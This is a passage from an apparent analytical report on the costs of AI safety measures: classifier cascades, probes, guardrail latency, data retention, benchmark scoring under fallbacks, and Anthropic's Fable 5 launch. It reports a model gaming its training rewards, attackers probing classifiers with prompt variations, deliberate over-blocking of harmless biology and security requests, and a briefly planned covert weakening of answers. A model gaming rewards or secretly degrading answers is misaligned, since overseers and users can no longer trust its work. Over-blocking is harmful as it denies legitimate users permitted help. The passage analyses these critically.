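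The agreement between 0.8% and 1% is reassuring but partly coincidental. The "last generation" in the 2026 paper is a new implementation with a smaller output classifier, so its overhead may not have been 23.7%. The guarded models also differ, and a classifier that adds 1% to the cost of running one model adds 3% if the model costs a third as much to run. Opus was Anthropic's more expensive line, so the percentage would probably be higher for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model on which Anthropic measured the refusal rate.

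### The arithmetic of a cascade

The cost of a two-stage cascade per request is

total cost = first-stage cost + share escalated × second-stage cost

In Cunningham and colleagues' cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second costs 1 per request, the total is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433 = 77% of this, as the paper reports. The cheap classifier costs more in total because it reads everything. Halving the share escalated would save only 12%, while halving the cost of the first classifier would save 38%.

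By this formula, running the second classifier on all traffic should cost 2.3 times as much as running the cascade. The paper reports a 5.4-fold saving over the exchange classifier and attributes a threefold saving to the updated second classifier alone, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade. The gap between 1.8 and 2.3 could come from rounding in the published inputs or from escalated exchanges being longer than average. Either way, a newer model and better engineering saved more than the two-stage design, which by itself would cut a company's bill roughly in half.

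The probe changed the arithmetic. With a first stage that costs almost nothing and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the total is

0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

This is 7.9 times cheaper than 0.433, consistent with the fall in the paper's index from 27.8 to 3.5. The cost is now proportional to the share of requests escalated, so it depends on who the users are. A chemical company with 30% of its requests escalated would pay more than five times as much per request for the same guardrail. Savings in the laboratory can also differ from those in production because the share escalated differs. On a collection of exchanges about dangerous weapons, such a cascade cost 100 times less than running the second classifier on everything. At the production system's escalation rate of 5.5%, it costs about 18 times less.

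### Why probes cost almost nothing

A language model turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, as the token passes through its layers. It has to calculate them to write its answer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, so the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion per token, roughly 21,000 times as many, because it has to process the text from scratch.

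Probes can be fairly accurate despite their small size. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built somewhat more complex probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as Gemini models prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

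A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. By the cascade formula, it escalated about 2% of requests to Flash, if those requests were of average length. Kramár and colleagues also describe a setting that made even fewer errors and escalated 8%, which would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash alone. The error bars on most of these settings overlap, so the savings are much more certain than the gains in accuracy.

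Probes have low running costs but other drawbacks. When Kramár and colleagues trained one directly on inputs of up to a million tokens, training cost 22 times as much as on short inputs. They avoided most of this cost by designing probes that learn from short inputs and still work on long ones. Probes also need access to the model's activations, so a business that rents a closed model cannot add its own. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. In a cascade, such a mistake usually leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

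### What the savings cost in refusals

On a like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third, rather than the 87% that Anthropic reports. Despite that overall drop, the refusal rate rose in the final step, from 0.036% with the two-stage cascade to 0.050% with the production system.

By the estimates above, that step saved $386 and added 14 refusals per 100,000 requests, or about $28 per extra refusal. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on who was refused. A chemist who loses an hour's work has lost more than $28, while refusing an attacker adds nothing to the tax. The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so some of the rise in refusals may reflect differences in what users asked.

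A saving also counts for little if it comes with weaker protection. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the production system (0.005 per thousand) and five in 569,000 on the cascade (0.009 per thousand). The production system's rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single discovery. If attempts are treated as independent, its 95% interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rates of all three earlier systems. The tests give no sign that the production system's savings weakened its protection, but they can't establish that it protects better than the earlier systems.

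### Guardrails that look fast because they stop the task

Delay is harder to measure when a guardrail can end a task early. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six guardrails on a simulated household robot, with either GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2 planning its actions. They gave the robot 300 safe tasks and calculated each guardrail's latency ratio, which is the average time per task with the guardrail divided by the average time without it. A ratio of 1 means no extra delay.

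| Guardrail | How it checks | Its own time per safe task (GPT-4o) | Latency ratio (GPT-4o) | Latency ratio (DeepSeek) | Safe tasks blocked (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules | 0.00 s | 1.03 | Slightly above 1 | 3.7% |
| Llama Guard and EMBGuard, eight setups | One call to a trained classifier | 0.12–0.60 s | 0.96–1.15 | 0.91–2.22 | 1.7–26.8% |
| MADRA | Debate between several models | 9.72 s | 2.67 | 4.70 | 5.7% |
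| RoboGuard | Rules that a language model adapts to each scene | 7.59 s | 2.77 | 15.05 | 3.3% |
| RoboSafe | A language model reasons about every action | 22.81 s | 4.45 | 20.40 | 74.9% |

The ratios range from 0.91 to 20.40. Wang and colleagues included blocked tasks in the averages and point out that these tasks end early, so a ratio below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that adding a check made the robot faster.

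The numbers support this explanation. The lowest ratio with GPT-4o, 0.96, belongs to a version of EMBGuard that reads the instruction before the robot starts planning. With DeepSeek it blocked 18% of safe tasks, and the rate with GPT-4o should be similar, because the check comes before the planner does anything. When this version stopped an attack, the task lasted between 6% and 24% of its normal time. If blocked safe tasks lasted 15% of normal and all the others ran at normal speed, the ratio would be

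0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.15 = 0.85

With a reported ratio of 0.96, the permitted tasks could therefore have run about 14% slower than without the guardrail. The lowest ratio with DeepSeek, 0.91, came from a version of Llama Guard that also blocked 18% of safe tasks.

Early endings can't be the only explanation, though, because with DeepSeek the same version of EMBGuard blocked 18% of safe tasks and still had a ratio above 1. The planner's speed may have varied between runs, or the unguarded robot may have been quicker with DeepSeek, so that any fixed delay would produce a larger ratio. RoboGuard's jump from 2.77 to 15.05 is equally hard to interpret without the times in seconds for both planners.

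A fairer test would compare times only on tasks that the guardrail allowed, and report the blocked ones separately. Another option is to divide the total time by the number of tasks completed. With GPT-4o, RoboSafe blocked 91% of safe tasks, and the robot completed 11.3% of them, compared with 64.8% without a guardrail. Its latency ratio of 4.45 then becomes

4.45 × 64.8 / 11.3 ≈ 25

so each completed task took about 25 times as long as it did without the guardrail. AgentSpec, which rarely interrupted a safe task, barely changes on this measure, from 1.03 to 1.05.

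## Development work, delay and costs passed to users

Testing a finished model cannot show the months its developer spent on safety or the forms a customer had to fill in before using it. The evidence on these costs comes from company announcements, accounts, contracts and billing terms, and is much more limited than the evidence on capability or refusals.

### What developers have disclosed

Leike's estimates for InstructGPT are still the clearest. He estimated its development cost at 5–20% of GPT-3's, and most of that probably paid for people's work. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* describes this cost as mostly independent of the model's size. For example, $10 million of alignment work would add 10% to the cost of a $100 million model and 1% to the cost of a $1 billion one. However, Leike expects companies to spend more on aligning expensive models because they have more at stake.

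OpenAI's alignment pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3. The steps had to run in sequence, from collecting prompts and sample answers to the final human evaluation, and most needed several attempts. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model within three months by reusing data and code. Neither figure is necessarily the delay to a product, which is

delay = release date with the safety work − release date without it

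If the sales team needed two of the three months to prepare the launch anyway, alignment delayed the release by one month.

No leading developer appears to publish a budget for safety staff, testing or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards). Anthropic's draft prospectus for its stock market listing did not disclose spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company did publish the share of its AI research computing power that went to safety, which was about 6% in a sample week in July 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself.

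Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). If the July week was typical and all of that money had gone to research, 6% would be about $540 million. This is a very rough ceiling, and the true figure is lower because much of the computing served customers. The estimate also leaves out salaries, which matter a lot here. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computation.

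Anthropic has published only partial information on staffing. In the month before it launched Claude Fable 5, it moved people from other teams to double the number working on cybersecurity safeguards, but it did not give the original number. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April, in which about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. Those engineers were roughly 3% of the 5,300 employees that the blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives for September. If each engineer stayed for two months, the work took 25 person-years, not counting the delay to new features.

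According to the same Anthropic post, the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview, an earlier model, in February because the model had learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for repair. Discarding the training lost at most a few days of work and the computation used in them. The freeze may not have delayed anything, since the company could still use existing tasks during the repairs.

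Testing time seems to be falling. Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses. In 24 tests, each pairing a question with a biological weapons classifier, the automated system beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. The comparison leaves out the time needed to build the system.

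### Costs that buy safety and usefulness together

Training on human feedback makes a model both safer and more useful, using the same labellers, code and computation. Accountants call the shared expense a joint cost. No measurement can determine how much of it is due to safety, so any split between safety and usefulness is a convention.

The choice of convention can change the tax several times over. Take an invented developer that spends $100 million on pretraining, $10 million on human feedback, and $2 million on refusal training and safety tests. The table gives its safety costs as a percentage of pretraining, next to Leike's range for InstructGPT, with the whole of that range treated as a joint cost:

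| Share of joint cost charged to safety | InstructGPT | Invented developer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5–20% | 12% |
| Half | 2.5–10% | 7% |
| None | 0% | 2% |

For a developer deciding whether to do the safety work, the relevant cost is the money it would save by skipping that work. A company that sells an assistant would pay for human feedback anyway, because customers want a model that follows instructions. Its tax is 2%, plus the cost of any feedback collected only for safety, such as rankings of answers to harmful requests. The 12% would be right only for a company whose alternative was to sell the raw pretrained model. Even then, the company should subtract whatever it earns from the model being more helpful.

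Under the "none" convention, which counts no part of a joint cost toward the tax, a developer can report a lower tax without spending less by merging its refusal training into its general human feedback training. The joint cost therefore belongs on a separate line, where readers can decide for themselves how much of it to attribute to safety.

Anthropic used a version of this convention for its 6% figure. The Business Times reports that Anthropic counted computation as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, and called the result conservative. The figure is conservative as a claim about how much Anthropic invests in safety, but errs on the low side as an estimate of what safety costs. If a further 10% of research computation had served both purposes equally, counting half of it as safety work would raise the figure to 11%, and counting all of it would raise it to 16%.

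People who want to slow AI development have a reason to prefer the same convention. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose rules for limiting the computation that companies spend on making AI more capable. They would rather misclassify some safety work as capability work than the reverse, since companies could otherwise relabel their research to escape the limit. They concede that the boundary is too fuzzy to classify everything correctly. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computation and publish how much goes to capability research. These figures would make companies easier to compare, but anyone using them to estimate the alignment tax would have to keep in mind how doubtful cases were classified.

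Anthropic's April freeze is also a joint cost. Some of the flagged tasks rewarded cheating, which is a safety problem, but others were broken, and broken tasks waste training even when safety is not a concern.

### One-off costs and the number of requests

A one-off cost such as building a classifier has to be spread over requests before anyone can add it to a running cost:

cost per request = F / N + v

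A mechanism's average cost per request is F/N + v, where F is the one-off cost, N is the number of requests the mechanism handles over its lifetime, and v is the running cost of each request. An F of $10 million adds a tenth of a cent per request over 10 billion requests and ten cents per request over 100 million.

In the estimate above, Anthropic's production classifiers cost about $56 to run per 100,000 requests, or 0.056 cents per request. A $10 million development cost would be nearly twice the running cost for 10 billion requests and almost 180 times the running cost for 100 million. At the lower volume, an analyst who reported only the running cost would leave out nearly all of the total cost.

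This is also why large companies can afford to develop guardrails that are cheaper to run. Replacing the two-stage cascade with the production system saved about $386 per 100,000 requests. If the replacement had cost $2 million to develop, it would have paid for itself after about 520 million requests. A firm with a million requests a year would never recover the money and should keep the cascade or buy a guardrail from another company.

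N is hard to predict because models are replaced quickly. Anthropic's *Covered Models* dates Fable 5 to June 9, 2026, Fable 5.1 to August 31 and Fable 5.2 to November 9, so the first two were each the newest version for less than three months. Assigning all the safety work to one version would overstate that version's cost if the next one reused the classifiers and training data. OpenAI's drop from nine months to three suggests a lot can be reused.

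### How required spending changes with capability

A developer's past spending says little about how much the next model will need. Let C be the total investment in making a technology more capable, and S(C) the total investment in safety needed to keep its risk at an accepted level. The required tax is then

t(C) = S(C) / C

This relationship is a safety tax function. Its shape depends on the kind of problem. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals more or less permanently, and applying them is cheap. Computer security is never finished, because each new system gives attackers new openings. A third possibility is a difficult stage in the middle, after which safety becomes easier again. These invented figures show what each would mean:

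| Kind of problem | Tax at C = $100 million | Tax at C = $1 billion | Tax at C = $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved once (S stays at $10 million) | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Ongoing (S grows with C) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Difficult middle stage | 10% | 30% | 10% |

A company that always spent 10% would be safe throughout in the first two cases. In the third, it would be $200 million short at the middle stage but would spend enough before and after. Accepting more risk lowers the required tax at every stage.

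Nobody knows which row describes AI. Leike observes that development cost barely depends on model size, which fits the first row, but also warns that current techniques will stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate. Developers would then need new methods, and the required tax could rise sharply. Anthropic's experience looks more like the second or third row. By spring 2026, it was producing training tasks faster than its systems could check them, even though it had improved those systems with each generation of models. The figure of 6% of research computation doesn't show which row applies, because it measures how much one company used, which may differ from how much safety required.

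### Data retention

Developers can also pass costs on to their customers. Anthropic's data retention rule is a well-documented example. Since Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept business customers' prompts and the model's answers for at least 30 days. This affected organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not store their data. Ordinary subscribers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the rule overrode existing agreements and had no opt-out at launch.

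Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works, and a classifier that checks each request separately can miss the pattern. Anthropic's employees cannot read the stored conversations by default, and a tamper-proof log records every human review.

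For a bank or hospital, the cost is mostly administrative. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that when a business lets another company hold its data, it has to notify its own customers and update contracts. After objections, Anthropic designed an alternative in which the data stays in the customer's cloud account and automated systems send warnings to the customer's staff. Anthropic does not charge for this, but the cloud provider bills for storage and data transfers, and the customer pays the people who review the warnings. Eligible customers can have zero data retention while Anthropic introduces the new system.

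Customers that could not accept the original retention rule could keep using older Claude models. For them, the rule worked like a fallback on every request, but Fable 5's flag rate would not include those requests. Measuring this loss requires finding out which customers stayed on an older model and how much worse that model does their work.

Accounts of OpenAI's data retention terms differ. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* contrasts Anthropic with OpenAI and other rivals that kept zero retention. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a policy similar to Anthropic's revised one in August. A buyer comparing the two companies therefore has to check the dates and contracts.

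### Verification and billing

Security professionals whose work Anthropic's classifiers block can apply to its *Cyber Verification Program* for fewer restrictions. The program is open only to paying customers and has offered three levels of access since October 2026. Individual applicants can get only the level called Defense. Anthropic at one point aimed to answer applications within two business days, but its instructions for the three-level version give seven.

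Suppose a team of five security testers costs $600 per person per day and gets 20% less done while it waits. Seven days of waiting would cost the team 5 × $600 × 0.2 × 7 = $4,200. This is another one-off cost, small for a team that uses the model all year but prohibitive for a team with a two-day job.

Some users also have to prove who they are. In *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic says it checks identity to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. It says a contractor, Persona, collects and holds the user's identity document and selfie. OpenAI's programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, also uses Persona. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a security researcher describes passing the identity check but still being refused access, after Anthropic's programme had granted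 it instantly. One complaint can't establish a failure rate, but companies could measure this burden on users by tracking the share of legitimate applicants they reject.

Users may even pay for a refusal. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* sets out the rules for two other models, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5:

- If a classifier for biology, for copying the model's reasoning or for developing advanced language models blocks a request before any output, Anthropic charges for it. Other requests blocked at that point are free.
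- If the block comes partway through an answer, the user pays for the input and for the text already written.
- If a weaker model then answers, the user pays for that answer separately.

If the blocked request costs 10 cents and the weaker model's answer costs 15, a biologist pays 25 cents for the weaker answer. Anthropic says the charge for blocked requests disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards and applies to the categories with the lowest false positive rates. Even with a low false positive rate, most of the charges can fall on legitimate users. If 100 of a million requests are harmful and the classifier catches them all, a false positive rate of 0.1% means it also blocks about 1,000 harmless requests, so roughly 10 in 11 charges are for harmless requests.

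An account that covers both the developer and its customers should count each cost once. The biologist pays the 10 cents to Anthropic, so only the computation behind the charge is a cost to the two together.

### The cost of waiting instead

These burdens should be compared with those of the developer's alternative, which may have been to release the model later. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Anthropic released a more precise biology classifier on August 7, 59 days after launch, which fits that estimate.

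Suppose Fable 5 was worth $1 million a day more to its users than the models they already had, and biology accounted for 4% of this. A 59-day delay would have cost users $59 million, while blocking biology for the same period cost them about $2.4 million. On these numbers, waiting would have been cheaper only if the delay had been shorter than about 2.4 days. Professional biologists would have gained little from waiting, since the August classifier still blocked work in areas such as virology and molecular design.

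The comparison favours an early release partly because it leaves out the risk. Broad blocking makes misuse of the model less likely but does not rule it out, so the comparison should also count the expected harm during those 59 days. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because a 59-day delay would have used up most of the 83 days in which Fable 5 was its newest version. Its estimate is also rough. With the same invented value, a two-week delay would cost users $14 million and a three-month delay about $90 million, so a developer that wants to justify a restriction can make the restriction's cost look small by assuming a long delay.

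## How averages hide concentrated costs

A safety mechanism can make a model useless for one profession and still have a low average cost. The average is a weighted sum over every domain d that people use the model for:

average cost = Σ (share of traffic in d × cost in d)

Suppose 2% of harmless requests are about biology, and a guardrail blocks all of them but only 0.1% of other harmless requests. Its average false positive rate is 0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 2.1%. Another guardrail that blocked 2.1% of harmless requests in every domain would have the same average. Its users would occasionally have to rephrase a question, whereas a biology lab using the first guardrail would have to buy a different model. If the developer of the first guardrail unblocked half of the biology requests, the lab would notice immediately, but the average would fall by only one percentage point.

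The same arithmetic applies to any group that a developer averages over, including speakers of a particular language and cyber defenders.

### Five fallback rates for one model

Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case. Its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and attempts to train a competing model on its answers. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. At launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

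Outside testers got very different figures. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a collection of ten tests. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives the rates from Agents' Last Exam and from Vals AI, another testing firm.

| Who measured | What they counted | Fallbacks or refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in GDPval-AA, a test of agents on ordinary professional work | 2% |
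| Anthropic | Users' sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in the Intelligence Index | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

All five can be true of the same classifiers, because the samples contained different shares of sensitive work. Suppose the classifiers flagged 98% of tasks in sensitive fields and 1% of all others. A sample in which a share s of the tasks is sensitive then has a flag rate of

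0.98 × s + 0.01 × (1 − s)

This gives 2% when s is 1%, about 5% when s is 4%, about 8% when s is 7%, and 35% when s is 35%. The inputs are invented, but the pattern fits what testers saw. Artificial Analysis recorded most of its fallbacks on science questions and few in GDPval-AA. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the fallback rate was 9%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*.

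The units being counted also differ in size. Heloir Yan points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic counted sessions, which can be anything from a single question to an eight-hour agent job. A block late in a long job wastes the work before it. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* describes biology tests of the next version, in which many refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median such case, the model had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens.

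The 35% from Agents' Last Exam is hard to reconcile with the test's scores. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, 17.6% of those that involved Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If 35% of tasks had involved Opus 4.8, the overall rate would have been 21.0%. A rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% did, so the testers may have weighted the tasks unequally or used different sets of tasks for the two figures.

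The same scores help check whether the flagged tasks were harder, a possibility raised earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 24.0% overall, so it must have done at least as well on the flagged ones. If those tasks were no harder for Fable 5 either, most of its 5.2-point drop came from the fallback.

### How to score a refusal

Developers who reach Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface (API) get a refusal by default and have to switch fallback on themselves. Testers therefore had to decide what a refusal was worth. Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that credited Opus 4.8's answers to the refused questions and one that counted every refusal as a failure:

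| Test | With fallback answers | Refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

On GPQA Diamond, the change moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The 37.6 points it lost had all come from correct answers by Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions. The overall index fell by only 0.22 points. If GPQA Diamond had made up even 1% of that index, its drop alone would have lowered the index by 0.38 points, so the index must contain almost no questions of this kind. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* lists GPQA, Terminal-Bench 2.1, MMLU Pro and MMMU as the tests that fallback mainly affected.

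Which GPQA score applied to a customer depended on whether fallback was on. Anthropic's app fell back to Opus 4.8, which answers most of these questions correctly, so its users got the performance in the first column, while developers who had not switched fallback on got the performance in the second.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that fallback models helped with 23 of 267 tasks on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1. Counting those 23 tasks as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%, a difference of 16 tasks, so the system passed 16 of them with help and failed the other seven.

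| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the fallback models' work | 227 / 267 | 85.0% |
| Count fallbacks as failures | 211 / 267 | 79.0% |
| Leave out tasks with a fallback | 211 / 244 | 86.5% |
| Assume that Fable 5.1 alone would have passed all 23 | 234 / 267 | 87.6% |

The last row gives the highest score the model could have reached without safeguards, assuming they did not affect the other 244 tasks. The safeguards therefore lowered the score by at most 2.6 points with fallback and at most 8.6 points without it. This calculation is useful to outsiders, who usually can't test the unrestricted model.

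The rule can also change which model scores higher. Vals AI (2026) scores Claude Opus 5 at 84.64% on the same test with fallback, and at 81.27% when fallbacks count as failures. Fable 5.1 leads by one task under the first rule, but Opus 5 leads by six under the second.

The same table can include results obtained under different rules for handling safeguard interventions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the score on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, rose from 17.1% for Fable 5 to 31.4% for Fable 5.1. According to the footnote, Fable 5 scored zero on any task where its safeguards intervened, while a fallback model completed such tasks for Fable 5.1. Some of the 14.3-point gain may therefore come from the different handling of these tasks.

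#### The model alone or the system as delivered

People who track how capable or dangerous AI is becoming need the model's score without safeguards, because safeguards can fail and approved organisations use the model with fewer of them. Leaving out the flagged tasks is a poor substitute, because the remaining tasks are an unrepresentative sample.

A buyer needs the score of the system as delivered, with the fallback setting the buyer will use. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that testers must now report what developers can count on as well as a model's peak score. It also warns that a delivered score can go out of date, since Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz applies the same reasoning to safety tests. Anthropic ran its agentic safety tests only on Mythos 5, to separate the model's own behaviour from the effect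 of the safeguards. Mowshowitz calls this a mistake, because the public uses Fable.

The alignment tax is the difference between the two scores, so measuring it requires both. If a tester can obtain only the delivered score, it is still worth publishing with the test date, the fallback setting and the share of tasks flagged.

### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with one more safeguard, meant to stop competitors from using it to develop their own leading models. It covered requests about topics like pretraining pipelines and AI chip design. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original description from the system card, the 319-page document on the model's tests and safeguards. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective, without telling the user, by altering the prompt,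 steering the model's internal signals or adding a small set of trained weights.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Within those organisations, the share of traffic affected could be much higher. If they made up 0.1% of all organisations and had average traffic, 0.03 / 0.1 = 30% of their requests would get weakened answers. AI developers probably send far more requests than most customers, which would lower the share. At ten times the average traffic, it would be 3%, still a hundred times the overall figure of 0.03%.

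Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the policy analyst Dean Ball called the policy "secret sabotage", and that Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued it would concentrate power in the leading lab. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, found the visible filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and considered the hidden one the damaging part.

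Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch and apologised. Flagged requests about developing leading models would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API users would get a reason for the refusal. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company explained that it had originally hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one to find out what triggers it, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one can have a narrower target and cause very few false positives.

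Mowshowitz accepts that reasoning but thinks the hidden version was much worse overall. He argues that if 3% of requests come from people who worry about secret weakening, the harm could exceed that of a visible fallback on 0.3% of requests, ten times as many as Anthropic had planned to weaken. The numbers are invented, but he identifies a real harm. A developer who gets a poor answer about training code can't tell whether the model made a mistake or held something back, and may have to check every answer. Counting only affected requests would miss this harm, and would record the reversal as an increase in the alignment tax if the visible classifier flagged more requests.

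#### Why nobody outside could count it

Users can count refusals and visible fallbacks, though this sometimes takes effort. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded each fallback in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs. Hidden weakening leaves no log entry. A random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about three weakened answers, and they would look like ordinary poor ones.

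Testers could instead ask many questions about pretraining and compare Fable 5's answers with those of Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 did worse there and better everywhere else, they would have good reason to suspect a safeguard. But to measure how much of the shortfall the safeguard caused, they would have to run the same model with it switched off, and they would still not know how often it affected ordinary traffic. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that critics made the same point, objecting that a hidden penalty makes the model's real performance impossible to assess. Some users were sure that the true rate was far above 0.03%, and only Anthropic had the data to prove them wrong.

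Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) replaces the 0.03% estimate with a statement that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research.

### Why the launch was so cautious

Anthropic expected the visible safeguards to block many harmless requests. In cybersecurity and biology, the same question can come from a professional or an attacker, and the company expected well-resourced attackers to keep trying to get through. It therefore added what it calls a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose. The margin catches some harmful requests that look innocent, and it means a small weakness in the classifiers is likely to expose something harmless first. Fable 5's margin was larger than that of any earlier Anthropic launch.

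The immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that standard cancer terminology triggered the safeguards, according to IlSoftware.it.

Mowshowitz defends the launch by arguing that people were comparing Fable 5 with the wrong alternative. Anthropic was never going to give the public Mythos 5, so the realistic choice was between being sent to Opus 4.8 about 5% of the time and using it all the time. By this standard a biologist lost almost nothing, since Opus 4.8 was still available on the same terms as before. The argument strongly supports releasing Fable 5 with crude safeguards over not releasing it, but it does not justify any particular width of the safety margin, because a more precise classifier was also a possible, if slower, alternative. The tax was also not zero, because the biologist lost nearly everything that was new compared with Mythos 5, the baseline that isolates the effect of the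 safeguards.

### The August retuning

To make its biology classifier more precise in August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define harmful content and retrained the classifier. In tests across its products, Anthropic found about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks. How much difference that made to a group of users depended on how many of their fallbacks had concerned biology. If the other fallbacks did not change, then

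fall in all fallbacks = biology's share of earlier fallbacks × 85%

Suppose biology had caused 80% of the fallbacks in a chat app and 10% of those in a programming tool. The same update would then remove 68% of all fallbacks in the chat app but only 8.5% in the programming tool, where most users would barely notice it.

The 85% is an average over very different biology requests. Anthropic expected the largest improvement on everyday health and educational questions, such as interpreting lab results. It also expected clinicians to get more help, but professional researchers gained little.

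Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it did not publish what share of harmful requests either the old or the new version misses. It attributes the 85% drop in fallbacks to a classifier that is better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. This is plausible given the retraining, but the fallback figures alone can't confirm it, because any developer could get the same drop by flagging fewer requests.

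### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

When Fable 5.1 came out, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* listed 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions among the changes. This is the same 85% improvement from August, measured from Fable 5's launch. Anyone who took it for a second reduction would conclude that fallbacks had fallen by almost 98%. Anthropic had also narrowed its description, from biology-related fallbacks in general to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

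The change was in cybersecurity, where Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. In the same announcement, Anthropic also described this as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different claim. Part of the decline came from letting Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic had previously considered ambiguous and deliberately blocked, accepting the loss. The classifier may also have become more precise, but the 60% figure combines any such improvement with the policy change.

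Artificial Analysis found that fallback models wrote about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens across its index. This figure can't be compared directly with Fable 5's 8%, which was a share of tasks. A fallback model can write only a small part of a task's text, and long answers count for more when the unit is tokens.

The later drop in blocks with Fable 5.2 (55% overall, 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology) shows how common each kind was under Fable 5.1, if nearly all blocks fell into these two categories. With cybersecurity's share as c,

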